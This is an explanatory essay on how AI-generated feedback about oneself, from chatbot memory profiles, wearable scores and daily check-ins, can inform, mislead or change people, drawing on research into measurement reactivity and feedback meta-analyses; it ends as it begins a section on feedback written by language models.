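# How AI-generated feedback about oneself alters self-knowledge and behavior

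## Ways of knowing oneself and kinds of feedback

AI-generated feedback about oneself is information about a person's states, habits, abilities or traits that a computer system derives from that person's own data and shows to them. Examples include a sleep score on a watch and a chatbot's summary of a year of conversations. Such feedback can reveal things people had missed, mislead them, or change what it describes.

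Ruth, a hypothetical user, has given an AI assistant access to her messages, sleep data and calendar. The assistant tells her that she seems anxious on Sunday evenings. It infers this because her messages after six on Sundays are shorter than on other days, she falls asleep about forty minutes later than usual, and most of her Mondays start with a nine o'clock meeting. The remark may be right, and Ruth may never have noticed her anxiety. It may be wrong because she stays up on Sundays to phone a sister in another time zone and types less while she talks. Or it may be wrong at first but become right a month later, because she has begun to check herself for nerves every Sunday and now finds that she is nervous.

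In *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself*, Blashki (2026), a Melbourne doctor, imagines an assistant that points out how a user's questions have drifted over three months toward stress, sleep and coping, and asks if they are doing okay. Existing products come close to this. Since August 2026, users on ChatGPT's Plus and Pro plans have been able to set up tasks that start when a new Gmail or Slack message arrives, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026).

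### Knowledge, understanding and narrative

*Knowing oneself through and with AI* (Osler, 2025) distinguishes three things that such a remark might affect. Self-knowledge is, broadly, factual information about oneself, such as the fact that Ruth falls asleep later on Sundays. Self-understanding is the interpretation of that information, of one's actions and of one's sense of who one is. An example is Ruth's understanding that she falls asleep later because work worries her. A self-narrative is the story a person constructs about who they are and are becoming. Ruth's could include "I have never coped well with pressure, and this job is wearing me down."

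Many philosophers hold that a belief counts as knowledge only if it is true and the person has good grounds for it. This definition is useful here because an assistant's lucky guess could leave someone with a true belief about themselves but no good reason to hold it. Psychologists use a looser term, self-concept, for whatever a person believes about their own traits and abilities, correct or not.

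Learning more facts about oneself can help or hinder the story one tells about one's life. Osler discusses a mood tracker that shows a depressed user that earlier low periods passed within weeks, which may help the user stay hopeful. A similar record of many years of depression might make it harder for someone who has recovered to form a new story about being content. Facts are also easier to check than life stories. A laboratory can test when a person fell asleep, but no instrument measures whether they have told their life story correctly. Osler still thinks something has clearly gone wrong when a cruel person sees themselves as self-sacrificing.

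### How people know themselves without a machine

Ruth can ask herself how she feels. Few methods are better than introspection at identifying a present mood or pain, but it is much less reliable for causes. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. No shopper gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it could have mattered. A trivial choice in a shop doesn't prove that people are always wrong about their reasons, but it does suggest that Ruth could be right that she feels uneasy and wrong that Monday's meeting is why.

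Ruth can also learn about herself by watching what she does. The psychologist Daryl Bem argued in *Self-Perception Theory* (1972) that when people's inner cues are weak or ambiguous, they partly infer their attitudes and emotions from their own behavior and its circumstances, much as an outsider would. Ruth notices that she has cleaned the kitchen twice since lunch and concludes that something is bothering her. The method fails when the behavior that comes to mind is a skewed sample. Salancik and Conway (1975) asked students whether they did various religious things "on occasion" or "frequently". Students agreed more readily to "on occasion", and those whom the wording led to endorse more religious acts then rated themselves as more religious, though their conduct had not changed.

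Tracking devices also determine the sample. As Osler points out, fitness apps count steps because phones and watches can do so fairly accurately, and step counts then come to stand for fitness. Bem's theory also predicts that people who are unsure what they feel are most open to such influence. The remark should influence Ruth less if she is clearly calm on a Sunday than if she is vaguely out of sorts.

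Other people are the remaining source of self-knowledge. Osler says her sister would confirm a story about her being bossy but doubt one about her being quiet, a check that a diary cannot provide. But families keep retelling childhood mistakes, malicious partners discourage talk of independence, and stereotypes affect whose accounts of themselves others listen to. Well-meaning observers also have blind spots. *Who Knows What About a Person?* (Vazire, 2010) compared 165 people's ratings of themselves with ratings from friends and strangers, and checked all of them against behavior in laboratory tests. Friends were the best judges of traits related to intellect, while the participants themselves were the best judges of traits related to anxiety. This evidence gives people reason to trust their own judgment of their anxiety over an observer's. Ruth's assistant is also an unusual observer, because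 it has more records than any friend has but no access to what she does away from her devices.

### Five kinds of feedback

The assistant could have used the same records to show Ruth quite different things. The table lists them from least to most interpretive.

| Kind of feedback | What Ruth might read | What it adds to the records |
|---|---|---|
| Raw measurement | "You fell asleep at 12:40 a.m." | A rule for what counts as sleep |
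| Score | "Sleep score: 61 out of 100" | A choice of ingredients and their weights |
| Emotion label | "You seem anxious on Sunday evenings" | A claim about an inner state |
| Trait description | "You are a worrier" | A claim that the pattern is lasting and comes from her, not her situation |
| Story about one's life | "Since you changed jobs, work has eaten your weekends" | A selection of events, with a cause and a direction |

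Even the first row involves some inference, since a watch estimates sleep from signals such as movement and pulse. Scores involve more. *Apple's new Health app returns in the first iOS 27.3 beta* (Cipriani, 2026) quotes Apple's announcement of the app, which describes a "Health Age" that combines measures including resting heart rate, sleep, heart rate variability and VO2 max (the most oxygen a body can use in exercise) into one figure to compare with the user's real age. Users can't tell from the figure alone which measure changed it. Osler, drawing on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, worries that such numbers give people a pleasant feeling of having understood, which stops them from asking further questions.

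Trait descriptions and stories about users can take playful forms. Spotify, the music service, gives listeners a "listening personality" such as The Connoisseur or The Time Traveller. Apple's photo software sets family Christmas pictures to sentimental music, which suggests a loving, supportive family, perhaps because the angry faces are missing or nobody photographed the arguments. The more interpretive a statement is, the less users have to check it against, but that doesn't necessarily make it more harmful. A wrong blood-pressure reading could do more damage than a fanciful personality type that nobody takes seriously.

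### What products did in late 2026

ChatGPT's memory began in 2024 as a list of notes, mostly things the user had asked it to keep. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the system that replaced the list in June 2026, a background process that builds a description of the user from many past conversations and revises it over time. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reported that this description appears as a written summary with sections on topics such as work, hobbies and travel. Users can correct the summary and, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, see which information personalized an answer. In December 2025 OpenAI released a yearly recap in five English-speaking countries. It listed a user's themes and assigned an "archetype" and awards such as "Creative Debugger", according to eWEEK's *OpenAI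 Debuts Personalized Year-in-Review ChatGPT Experience for Users* (2025). A year later some people were making their own recaps, and TGRT Haber's *CHATGPT özeti için Spotify Wrapped promptu girerek 2026 yılına göz atın* (2026) told Turkish readers how to prompt the chatbot for one covering their interests, goals and turning points in 2026.

Some wearables now come with a chatbot that interprets their readings. Boxall (2026), in *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026, but I don't trust them*, names Google's Health Coach and the AI Advisor of Oura, a maker of sensor rings. Boxall also cites a poll of 2,000 British adults in which 60% had at some point looked at wearable data and not understood it. The chatbots are meant to help with this. Evans (2026), in *I wanted to hate Google Health's new AI Coach chatbot*, came round to Google's coach after a week. Other users found its comments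 inane, and Google let them hide it, as TechRadar's *The latest Google Health update lets you hide the AI Coach* reported. Apple's new Health app, with daily summaries, recommendations and the Health Age, was in beta testing in November 2026. Espósito (2026), in *5 iOS 27.3 changes coming to your Apple devices by 2027*, listed it on November 22 among features to come.

### From data to new data

All these products set the same sequence going:

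data → inference → disclosure → uptake → changed behavior → new data

An inference is the system's conclusion about the user, disclosure is showing it to them, and uptake is the user coming to believe it. Each of these steps can fail independently of the others.

The records an AI draws on may cover only part of a person's life. Phone calls, for example, may leave no text behind. In 2025 the software developer Simon Willison used a prompt to extract ChatGPT's profile of him, which Schneier reproduces at length in *What LLMs Know About Their Users*. The profile described an avid birdwatcher with a particular fondness for pelicans. Willison agreed about the pelicans but objected that he had other interests. He did most of his chatbot work on a rival product, so ChatGPT had no record of it.

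**Inference.** Anxiety could explain a user's short messages and late nights, but so could a long phone call. An inference can also go out of date. OpenAI gives the example of a chatbot that suggests late-night food in Singapore after the user's trip there has ended. The Decoder reported that the score on OpenAI's own test of whether memory stays current rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% with the new system.

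AI systems make many inferences about people that those people never see. Willison's profile included a tally that rated 9 of 121 recent messages as "bad interaction quality", which a user would be unlikely to expect. The new summary page makes more of this visible, but Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* reports OpenAI's acknowledgment that the page may not show everything ChatGPT remembers. A hidden inference can affect the answers Ruth gets without giving her any chance to object. Showing her the inference can also mislead her if the evidence for it is left out. For example, "You seem anxious" invites a different response from "you sleep later on Sundays and write less; is something going on?", which includes the observations behind the question.

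**Uptake.** Ruth may reject a true remark or accept a false one. Blashki received a yearly summary that found three themes in 909 conversations, and was later bothered by having accepted it "without question", as if it were a considered verdict. The summary was accurate, so the episode shows how easily uptake can happen, but not whether it leads to error. Deference goes further than belief, because the person sets aside their own judgment of themselves in favor of the system's. Osler thinks people are drawn to defer to chatbots because they experience them both as impartial technology and as something like a conversation partner. When deference makes people's beliefs about themselves less accurate or less their own, it is a form of what philosophers call epistemic harm, damage to a person as a knower.

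**Changed behavior.** Ruth might move the Monday meeting, which could help even if the remark was wrong. She might also cut short the calls to her sister so she can sleep, and lose something she valued. Boxall went to a doctor partly because of readings from wearables, learned that nothing was wrong, and wondered whether constant access to the data had made small, perhaps meaningless changes too noticeable.

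**New data.** Whatever Ruth does next enters the records. If she starts writing to friends about her "Sunday nerves", a phrase she would never have used before, the assistant has better evidence of anxiety than before, but its own remark produced that evidence. Computer scientists call a prediction that changes the outcome it predicts a performative prediction. Osler describes a similar loop on the video app TikTok, which shows more pottery videos to a viewer with a passing interest in pottery until the viewer comes to see pottery as part of who they are. Later agreement between the assistant and the data is therefore weak evidence that the assistant was originally right.

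### Measuring whether the telling matters

We cannot tell from Ruth's case alone what the remark did to her, because nobody can observe the same Sunday without it. Experiments compare groups instead. Suppose a researcher picks 100 of 200 people at random and tells them that they seem anxious on Sunday evenings, whatever their data show. This sham feedback has no connection to anyone's messages or sleep, so any resulting difference between the groups comes from being told. The next Sunday, everyone rates their anxiety from 0 to 100. The average is 54 among those who read the remark and 50 among the others. The standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their group's average, is 10 in both groups.

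The effect size d is the difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation:

d = (54 − 50) / 10 = 0.4

Dividing by the spread lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. With a standard deviation of 20, the same four points would give a d of only 0.2, because they would be harder to distinguish from the ordinary variation between people. As a rough convention, the statistician Jacob Cohen called 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.4 means that a random person who read the remark would report more anxiety than a random person from the other group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the remark had no effect. An average can also hide very different reactions. The four-point gap could arise because everyone became slightly more anxious, or because one reader in ten went up by forty points and the rest didn't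 change.

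## How being measured changes people before they are told anything

In the imaginary experiment on Sunday anxiety, filling in the rating scale might itself have made everyone slightly more anxious. Comparing the two groups can't reveal this, since the effect would raise both averages equally. Psychologists use the term "reactivity" for changes in a person caused by being measured or observed. Ruth's assistant could affect her in this way by asking questions or collecting sensor data, even if it never told her its conclusions.

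Most of the evidence comes from medical research, where reactivity can bias trials. If researchers testing a walking program give everyone a step counter, the counters may make the comparison group walk more too, which would make the program look less effective than it is. A British project called MERIT (MEasurement Reactions In Trials) reviewed the problem to advise people who design trials. In the project's full report, *Reducing bias in trials from reactions to measurement*, French, Miles and colleagues (2021) concluded that researchers can be confident of reactivity in only a few areas, chiefly questionnaires about behavior and step counters.

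### How a question might change the person who answers it

Suppose the assistant asks Ruth how many evenings she drank alcohol last week. The question may draw her attention to her drinking, so that she notices a glass she would otherwise have poured without thinking. Or she may count five evenings, feel that three would be about right, and cut back. She may also want to look good to herself or to the company that stores her answers. If the assistant asks whether she plans to drink less next month, she may form an intention while answering that she did not have before. *Bias due to MEasurement Reactions In Trials to improve health (MERIT)* (Miles, Elbourne and colleagues, 2018) cites interview research in which people developed new beliefs by filling in a questionnaire.

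These explanations are hard to tell apart. French and colleagues describe two large reviews that looked for evidence by comparing which questions and behaviors produced the biggest changes. Spangenberg and colleagues found some support for each of the four explanations they examined, while Wood and colleagues found little support for any of theirs.

People's reports can also change while their behavior stays the same. If Ruth answers "three evenings" when asked again a month later, researchers who have only her answers can't tell whether she is drinking less or has stopped counting a small glass with dinner.

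### Questions about health behavior

The best-studied form of reactivity is the question-behavior effect, in which asking people about a behavior changes how much they do it. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 randomized trials with about 104,000 participants. In each trial, one group answered questions in a questionnaire or interview and a comparison group did not. The researchers compared how often people in each group did things such as going for screening, getting vaccinated and exercising.

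The pooled effect was very small (d = 0.06, 95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.09). A random person from the questioned group would do more of the healthy behavior than a random person from the other group about 52% of the time. If half of patients would attend a health check anyway, an effect of this size would raise attendance to about 53%.

Results varied a good deal between trials, with an estimated 54% of the variation going beyond chance (I² = 54%). The pooled effect was 0.50 for flossing and 0.21 for physical activity, but only 0.04 for attending screening, so the overall average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular question.

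The average is also open to doubt. The effect remained, at 0.07, when Miles and colleagues kept only the 22 trials with a low risk of bias, judged by such things as proper randomization and blinding. But they also found signs of publication bias, meaning that trials with disappointing results were less likely to be published. Researchers can guard against this by registering their plans before they start. The six trials that did so, with about 59,000 participants in total, had a pooled effect of −0.02 (interval −0.07 to 0.04), compared with 0.09 for the other 37.

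The low-risk result is inconclusive because the average excludes any well-run trial that found no effect and went unpublished. French and colleagues consider this a particular danger here, since many researchers tested the question-behavior effect as a sideline to another study and could easily have left out a null result. Miles and colleagues still conclude that the effect is real, though small and inconsistent. The registered trials justify somewhat more doubt, but they covered such different behaviors that their average can't rule out that some questions affect some people.

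Earlier reviews reported larger effects, from 0.09 to 0.28. French and colleagues scored these reviews on a 16-point quality checklist. The two reviews with the largest effects got 3 and 3.5 points, and the two with the smallest got 8.5 and 9.

Research on alcohol shows how an early positive result can shrink. McCambridge and Kypri (2011), in *Can Simply Answering Research Questions Change Behaviour?*, found ten trials testing whether questions about drinking affect drinking, eight of them with usable data. People who had answered the fuller set of questions later reported drinking 13.7 grams less alcohol a week, about one standard American drink, though the confidence interval (−0.17 to 27.6 grams) just included zero. They also scored one point lower on AUDIT, the World Health Organization's screening questionnaire for risky drinking, but reported drinking as much as the others on the days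 they drank. In the five trials with university students, the weekly difference was 21.8 grams.

The reduction of one drink a week was about 35% of the known effect of the short counseling sessions that many of these trials tested. If the questions alone produce a third of the benefit, trials that question both groups will make the counseling look less useful than it is.

All the drinking figures came from the participants themselves, so some of the apparent drop in drinking may have come from people learning to admit to less. But the comparison groups in five of the eight trials also answered a few questions about drinking, which would have hidden part of any effect. In a later review, published in 2020, Miles and colleagues pooled eight alcohol trials, including a Swedish one with more than 5,000 students, and found an effect of 0.03, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

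### Questions about illness and confidence

An assistant like Ruth's is more likely to ask about feelings than about flossing. French and colleagues cite randomized studies in which people who filled in questionnaires about the consequences of an illness reported more anxiety than people who hadn't. According to the 2018 MERIT protocol, people also score higher on anxiety when the anxiety questions come at the end of a questionnaire rather than the beginning, and when they answer them for the first time rather than on later occasions. If someone's score drops from the first week to the second, they may therefore have become more familiar with the questions rather than calmer.

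Asking people how confident they are can affect how well they perform. Double and Birney (2019) review experiments on this, including their own, in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*. In one, students solved Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test based on completing visual patterns. Those who rated their confidence after each item did better than those who didn't. In another, with older adults, the ratings helped people who already thought of themselves as good reasoners and hurt people who didn't, even after the researchers accounted for their actual reasoning ability.

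Double and Birney suggest that the ratings direct people's attention to what they already believe about themselves. In support of this, the effect of self-confidence appeared even when people rated their confidence about an irrelevant question, whether two squares were the same color. The effect weakened when researchers replaced the word "confident" with "likely".

In another experiment, people who had rated their confidence throughout a reasoning task were worse afterward at judging how well they had done. Their final estimates also stayed closer to what they had predicted before starting. Repeated self-assessment apparently led them to rely more on their prior opinion of themselves and less on how they had just performed.

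Other researchers found that confidence ratings had no effect, for example with general-knowledge questions. Some of them compared separate experiments instead of assigning people at random within one, which makes their results harder to interpret. Equal averages can also hide opposite effects. In Double and Birney's experiment with older adults, the gains of confident participants canceled out the losses of unconfident ones.

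The effect of being measured also seems to depend on what the question asks for. Double and Birney describe a meta-analysis of 94 studies in which people talked through a task while doing it. Just saying their thoughts aloud made no difference to their performance, but having to explain them improved it.

### When monitoring changes nothing

The idea that people behave differently when watched goes back to studies at the Hawthorne Works, an electrical factory in Illinois, between 1924 and 1932. Researchers changed the lighting and the rest breaks, and productivity seemed to rise whatever they did. Historians and economists have since disputed those findings. The idea is hard to test fairly because researchers would have to measure how people behave when nobody is measuring them.

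Häusser, Janurek and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence of reactivity in accelerometry‐based measurement of physical activity and sleep*, misled students about what their motion sensors recorded. Students wore a red sensor for one week and a black one for another, in random order. The researchers told them that the red sensor recorded physical activity and the black one sleep, but both sensors recorded both. Short daily questionnaires about activity or sleep reinforced the story. The researchers could then compare each student's activity in a week when they thought it was being recorded with a week when they thought it wasn't.

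In the first experiment, 94 students took an average of 11,255 steps a day when they believed the sensor was tracking activity and 11,333 when they believed it was tracking sleep. They slept 430 minutes a night when they believed it was tracking sleep and 431 when they didn't. These students knew the whole plan in advance, so they might have adjusted their behavior in both weeks. In a second experiment, 75 students learned about the second week's measurement only when it began. Again the researchers found no difference in steps, vigorous activity, sleep duration or sleep efficiency. Their statistical tests favored "no effect" over the alternative by factors of 4 to 17.

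The smallest effects the experiments could detect were about d = 0.25 to 0.29 for activity and 0.29 to 0.32 for sleep, so they would have missed an effect the size of the one in the questionnaire trials. The students also knew in both weeks that they were wearing a sensor, so the design couldn't pick up any general effect of taking part in a study. Most of them were young women who were already fairly active, and they may have had less room to improve than people trying to lose weight or sleep better. Häusser and colleagues didn't measure intentions, so some students may have resolved to walk more without doing so.

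Toledo, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior*, studied monitoring that was much harder to ignore. For a week, 315 American adults wore a motion sensor on the thigh while a phone prompted them five times a day to report how long they had been active or sitting. The researchers randomly assigned participants to report on either the previous five minutes or the previous two hours.

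Sensor-measured activity stayed fairly steady all week, but the two-hour reports drifted. On the first day, that group reported 15.2 more active minutes per hour than the sensor recorded. The gap shrank to 11.9 minutes on the fourth day and grew again to 13.6 on the seventh. Some gap was inevitable, because the sensor data covered only stepping and people count other things as activity, but if their definition of activity had stayed the same, it wouldn't explain why the gap changed from day to day. The five-minute reports were even further from the sensor data, but the researchers found no systematic drift in them.

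This study had no unmonitored group. If someone exercised for half an hour every day because of the study, their activity would look as steady as that of someone who changed nothing. The design could detect only effects that grew or faded during the week. Toledo and colleagues cite one such effect, from a study in which women at raised risk of heart disease took about 800 extra steps on the first day. Häusser and colleagues checked their data for a first-day effect and found none.

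### A step count on display and a sealed sensor

Häusser and colleagues' result seems to conflict with an earlier meta-analysis, in which the average effect of digital activity measurement was d = 0.27. But 13 of its 18 estimates were compatible with no effect, and two pedometer studies, with effects of 0.84 and 0.65, accounted for much of the average. French and colleagues report that pedometers increase activity particularly when people have a goal and can read their step counts.

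A readable counter lets people act on the number. Ruth can see at four in the afternoon that she has taken 6,200 steps and decide to walk home. With a sealed sensor, she has no number to compare with a goal and knows only that someone may look at the data later. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement*, a shorter paper of recommendations by French, Miles and colleagues (2021), cites a study that passed off sealed pedometers as "posture monitors". The sealed pedometers didn't make wearers more active, but unsealed ones did.

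People who can see their step count are already receiving feedback. The pedometer results therefore show little about the effect of being measured alone, and the sealed-sensor results don't show that a watch with a step display has no effect on its wearer.

### A daily "how are you feeling?"

In *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment*, Ottenstein, Hasselhorn and Lischetzke (2024) tested something close to a regular check-in by asking 313 students about their mood either three or nine times a day for a week. Average mood showed no trend. On average, the students became slightly more certain of what they were feeling, by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale over the week, with no detectable difference between those asked three times a day and those asked nine. An estimated 65% became more certain and 35% became less certain.

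The students' greater certainty doesn't show that they were more accurate. They may have come to know their moods better, or they may simply have got used to the scale. Because every student answered questions during the week, the researchers also couldn't tell whether asking had shifted everyone's mood from the start. Eisele, Vachon and colleagues also varied the number of daily questions in *A Mixed-Method Investigation Into Measurement Reactivity to the Experience Sampling Method*. According to Ottenstein and colleagues, that study found no increase in certainty and a decline in positive feelings.

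None of these researchers tested an AI assistant, so the following is an inference from their evidence. A daily "how are you feeling?" would probably do little to the average user's mood, but it might make Ruth surer of her answers without making them more accurate. The wording could matter too, since "How anxious are you today?" may lead her to consult her belief that she is an anxious person, much as the word "confident" seems to have done in the reasoning tests. Asking her to explain the feeling would probably affect her more than asking her to rate it.

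The assistant could also misread Ruth's answers. If her anxiety ratings drop during the first week because the questions have become familiar, it might attribute the drop to the breathing exercises it recommended on Tuesday. Some trial researchers take several measurements at the start and discard some, and an assistant could likewise ignore the first few days. Questions about the present moment may also be safer than questions about the whole day, because the two-hour reports drifted, though Toledo and colleagues studied activity, not mood.

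Some users might also react differently from the average. In an earlier experiment that Ottenstein and colleagues describe, people with few depressive symptoms became happier over time when researchers asked about their happiness often, while people with many symptoms became happier when researchers asked less often. A company that checked only its users' average mood could miss that a daily question was making some of them feel worse.

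## Why feedback on performance sometimes makes performance worse

Asking people questions or recording their sleep usually changes them little, but telling them how well they are doing can change them much more, sometimes for the worse. Most of the evidence comes from schools, workplaces and laboratories, where researchers have studied grades, appraisals and test scores for over a century. Psychologists call information about a person's task performance a "feedback intervention" when an outside agent gives it to affect that performance.

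For much of the twentieth century, researchers assumed that feedback helps. Kluger and DeNisi, in *Feedback Interventions* (1998), trace this belief largely to Edward Thorndike and Ammons. Thorndike argued in 1913 that positive feedback works like a reward and negative feedback like a punishment, so both should improve performance. In 1956, a widely cited review by Ammons concluded that feedback increases both learning and motivation. Ammons took people's liking for feedback as evidence that it motivates them, although someone can enjoy hearing about their work without wanting to improve it. Ammons also cited a mechanical device that immediately showed students whether their multiple-choice answers were right, but didn't mention that students learning Russian vocabulary had done worse with it.

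### What the 1996 meta-analysis included

Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance*, checked the belief that feedback improves performance against as many experiments as they could find. Their definition of a feedback intervention excluded what people learn from the task itself, such as seeing a ball miss the basket, and feedback that people seek on their own initiative. It also excluded personal remarks unrelated to performance, such as whether others find someone likable.

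They reviewed about 3,000 papers and technical reports. To qualify, a study needed a group that received feedback alone, a comparison group that received no feedback, a measure of performance, at least ten participants, and enough statistical detail to calculate an effect size. Only 131 papers qualified. These covered more than 12,000 people and yielded 607 effect sizes based on 23,663 observations, because some experiments measured the same participants more than once.

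Feedback improved performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, but in about 38% of the comparisons, the group with feedback did worse than the group without it.

### How a positive average can include so many negative effects

Feedback can improve performance on average and still often make it worse because its effects vary widely. The 607 effect sizes had a mean of 0.41 and a variance of 0.97, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.98. If the effects followed a bell curve, zero would lie 0.42 standard deviations below the mean, and about 34% of the effects would be negative. The real share was a little higher because the distribution wasn't a perfect bell curve.

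Chance produces some spread even if feedback always has the same effect. One group may happen to contain better readers, for example. The comparisons averaged about 39 observations each, and with two equal groups the variance that chance adds to d is roughly 4 divided by the total number of people. That gives 4 / 39, or 0.10. Kluger and DeNisi's own estimate was 0.09, so the share of the spread due to sampling error is:

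0.09 / 0.97 ≈ 9%

If sampling error were the only source of variation, the standard deviation would be 0.3 and only about 9% of the effects would be negative. Subtracting the variance due to sampling error (0.09) from the observed variance leaves 0.88, which is enough for a third of the effects to still be negative. Most of the negative effects must therefore have some other cause, such as the kind of feedback, the task, the people or flaws in the experiments.

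Each of the 607 effects compares two group averages, which can hide opposite reactions, so the results don't show that feedback harms a third of the people who receive it. The effects also aren't fully independent. Each paper supplied between four and five on average, so a laboratory with an unusual method could have had a lot of influence on the results.

Kluger and DeNisi found that, on average, telling people they had failed affected their performance no differently from telling them they had succeeded. This suggests that criticism alone does not explain why feedback sometimes makes performance worse.

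### Feedback intervention theory

Kluger and DeNisi proposed their own theory, which they called preliminary. Suppose Ruth asks her AI assistant for feedback on a draft of her monthly work report, and it replies that the draft is hard to follow.

According to the theory, Ruth compares this remark with a standard, such as wanting her colleagues to understand the report in ten minutes. If she falls short of the standard, she will want to close the gap. She may work harder on the draft, but she can also lower or abandon her standard, or decide the assistant is wrong. If the assistant tells her the report is already better than it needs to be, she may stop working on it.

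Ruth has many standards and can't attend to them all at once, so only the gaps she is paying attention to influence what she does. The theory sorts these gaps into three levels. The lowest level concerns the details of the task, such as a paragraph that gives three figures before explaining what they measure. The middle level concerns her motivation for the task as a whole, including whether she is working hard enough to finish by Friday. The top level concerns herself, such as whether she is any good at her job and what her manager thinks of her.

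People normally work with their attention somewhere between the details of the task and themselves, and feedback can move it either way. Telling Ruth "Explain the figures before you list them" directs her attention to the details, while telling her "This is the weakest report on your team" directs it to herself. Kluger and DeNisi predicted that feedback would become less effective as it moved people's attention from the task to the self.

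Thinking about herself could make Ruth's report worse because it uses mental capacity she needs for writing. It can also upset her, which may interfere with her work. Or she may try to protect her opinion of herself instead of improving the report, perhaps by blaming the template or switching to a task she is better at. Praise can be distracting too. If the assistant calls her a gifted writer, she may start wondering whether her manager has noticed.

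Kluger's other research may help explain why good and bad news had similar effects on average. The more favorable the feedback, the more pleasant people's feelings were and the more their thoughts wandered from the task. But arousal and thoughts about the task increased the further the feedback was above or below the standard. Good and bad news could therefore each have both helpful and harmful effects.

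Kluger and DeNisi expected attention to the self to help on simple tasks, much as an audience can make people faster at something they find easy. They cite an experiment by Kairi in which participants saw three lights and had to choose the one farthest from the other two. Some did this alone, and others did it with the experimenter sitting next to them. The second group moved their hand to the target faster but took slightly longer to start moving, although the delay was not statistically significant. The experiment tested the effect of being watched, not of feedback, but it shows how a single influence could improve one part of a performance and harm another.

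### Which kinds of feedback worked

Kluger and DeNisi tested the theory by coding features of the feedback and the tasks that should direct attention one way or the other, then comparing average effects. The table gives the main results, with the number of effect sizes behind each average in brackets.

| Feature | Mean d with the feature | Mean d without it |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback likely to discourage | −0.14 (49) | 0.33 (388) |
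| Praise | 0.09 (80) | 0.34 (358) |
| High threat to self-esteem, compared with low | 0.08 (102) | 0.47 (170) |
| Correct answer included | 0.43 (114) | 0.25 (197) |
| Change since earlier attempts included | 0.55 (50) | 0.28 (380) |
| Very complex task, compared with a simple one | 0.03 (107) | 0.55 (114) |
| Difficult goal set | 0.51 (37) | 0.30 (373) |
| Feedback given by a computer | 0.41 (87) | 0.23 (337) |

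Discouraging feedback was the only kind that made performance worse on average. Feedback with praise had almost no effect. People did better when they learned the right answer or how much they had improved, both of which concern the task. Feedback from computers also worked comparatively well, possibly because in the 1980s it was less likely than a supervisor's feedback to make people worry about what someone thought of them.

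Task complexity made the largest difference. Feedback had a medium effect on simple tasks and almost none on the most complex ones. Kluger and DeNisi (1998) note that, ironically, the people who need feedback most may benefit from it least. They advise practitioners to combine feedback with goals set beforehand and to test whether it works.

### How far the results support the theory

The evidence for some of these features is weak. Only 37 effects came from feedback combined with a difficult goal, which had an advantage of 0.21 over other feedback. How often people received feedback made little difference (0.32 for frequent feedback and 0.39 for infrequent). There is only inconsistent support for the idea, held by earlier researchers, that more specific feedback works better. Kluger and DeNisi also say they have no good explanation for why feedback works differently on different types of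 task, such as playing tennis and managing employees.

A more basic limitation is that Kluger and DeNisi coded the studies from published descriptions, long after most of the experiments had ended. They could record whether feedback included praise, but they had to judge how threatening it would have been to a participant's self-esteem. They had no measure of attention itself, only of features that should influence it. They also tested the theory on the same studies that had raised the puzzle, not on new ones.

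Praise was not randomly assigned to studies, so the studies that used it may have differed from the others in other ways. Perhaps they more often involved children or harder tasks. The difference between 0.09 and 0.34 may therefore partly reflect something other than praise.

Much of the table also fits a simpler explanation, that feedback works when it tells people something they can use, whether or not it draws attention to the self. Being told the correct answer gives them much more information than being told "Well done." On a complex task, someone may learn that they did badly without being able to work out what to change. But a lack of information should leave performance unchanged, so it can't easily explain why discouraging feedback had a negative effect. Attention to the self can explain it, but the effect was small (−0.14), so it provides only limited support for that explanation.

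### What later meta-analyses found

*The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020), a later meta-analysis of research in education, supported the information account. It combined 994 effect sizes from 435 studies with about 61,000 participants. The average effect was 0.55, or 0.48 without 35 extreme values. Some of those values are hard to believe, such as the effects above 10 reported in an earlier meta-analysis of music as a reward for learning. An effect of 0.8 usually counts as large.

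Feedback that gave people the most information had the largest effect. Rewards and punishments, which give little information about how to improve, had an average effect of 0.24. Corrective feedback, which shows students whether they were right and usually includes the correct answer, averaged 0.46. What Wisniewski and colleagues call high-information feedback, which also helps students monitor their attention, emotions or motivation while they learn, averaged 0.99.

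This last finding is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of Kluger and DeNisi's theory. A comment such as "you tend to stop checking your work when you get tired" directs a student's attention to themselves, yet such feedback seems to help. Hattie and Timperley, whose 2007 review Wisniewski and colleagues re-examined, had already distinguished feedback about how people regulate their work from feedback about the person, which is often praise, and found the second kind the least effective. Perhaps directing people's attention to themselves does harm mainly when it becomes about their worth, and helps when it shows them something they can change.

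The figure of 0.99 is probably too high an estimate of the effect such feedback would have elsewhere. It comes from only 42 effect sizes, and the researchers sorted the studies by reading their abstracts, which may not describe the feedback in detail. They also found signs of publication bias. Effects from journal articles averaged 0.49, while those from dissertations, which students submit whatever the result, averaged 0.36. Half of the effects come from 1985 or earlier.

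Only 17% of the effects were negative, less than half the share in Kluger and DeNisi's 1996 analysis, but this doesn't necessarily mean feedback is safer in schools. About a quarter of the effects came from studies that compared the same students before and after feedback, and students who practice something usually improve anyway. These before-and-after studies had an average effect of 0.63, while studies with a control group averaged 0.42, almost the same as Kluger and DeNisi's 0.41. Some agreement is to be expected, though, because the newer analysis reused data from the educational studies in the older one.

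Feedback improved motivation less than it improved learning. The average effect on outcomes such as persistence and interest was 0.33, and 21% of these effects were negative. Rewards or punishments accounted for 86% of the negative effects.

### Feedback written by language models

A language model can write a paragraph of comments on every essay in a class, while a busy teacher might only have time for a grade and a few words. Results so far are mixed, even though the longer comments should help if the amount of information is what matters.

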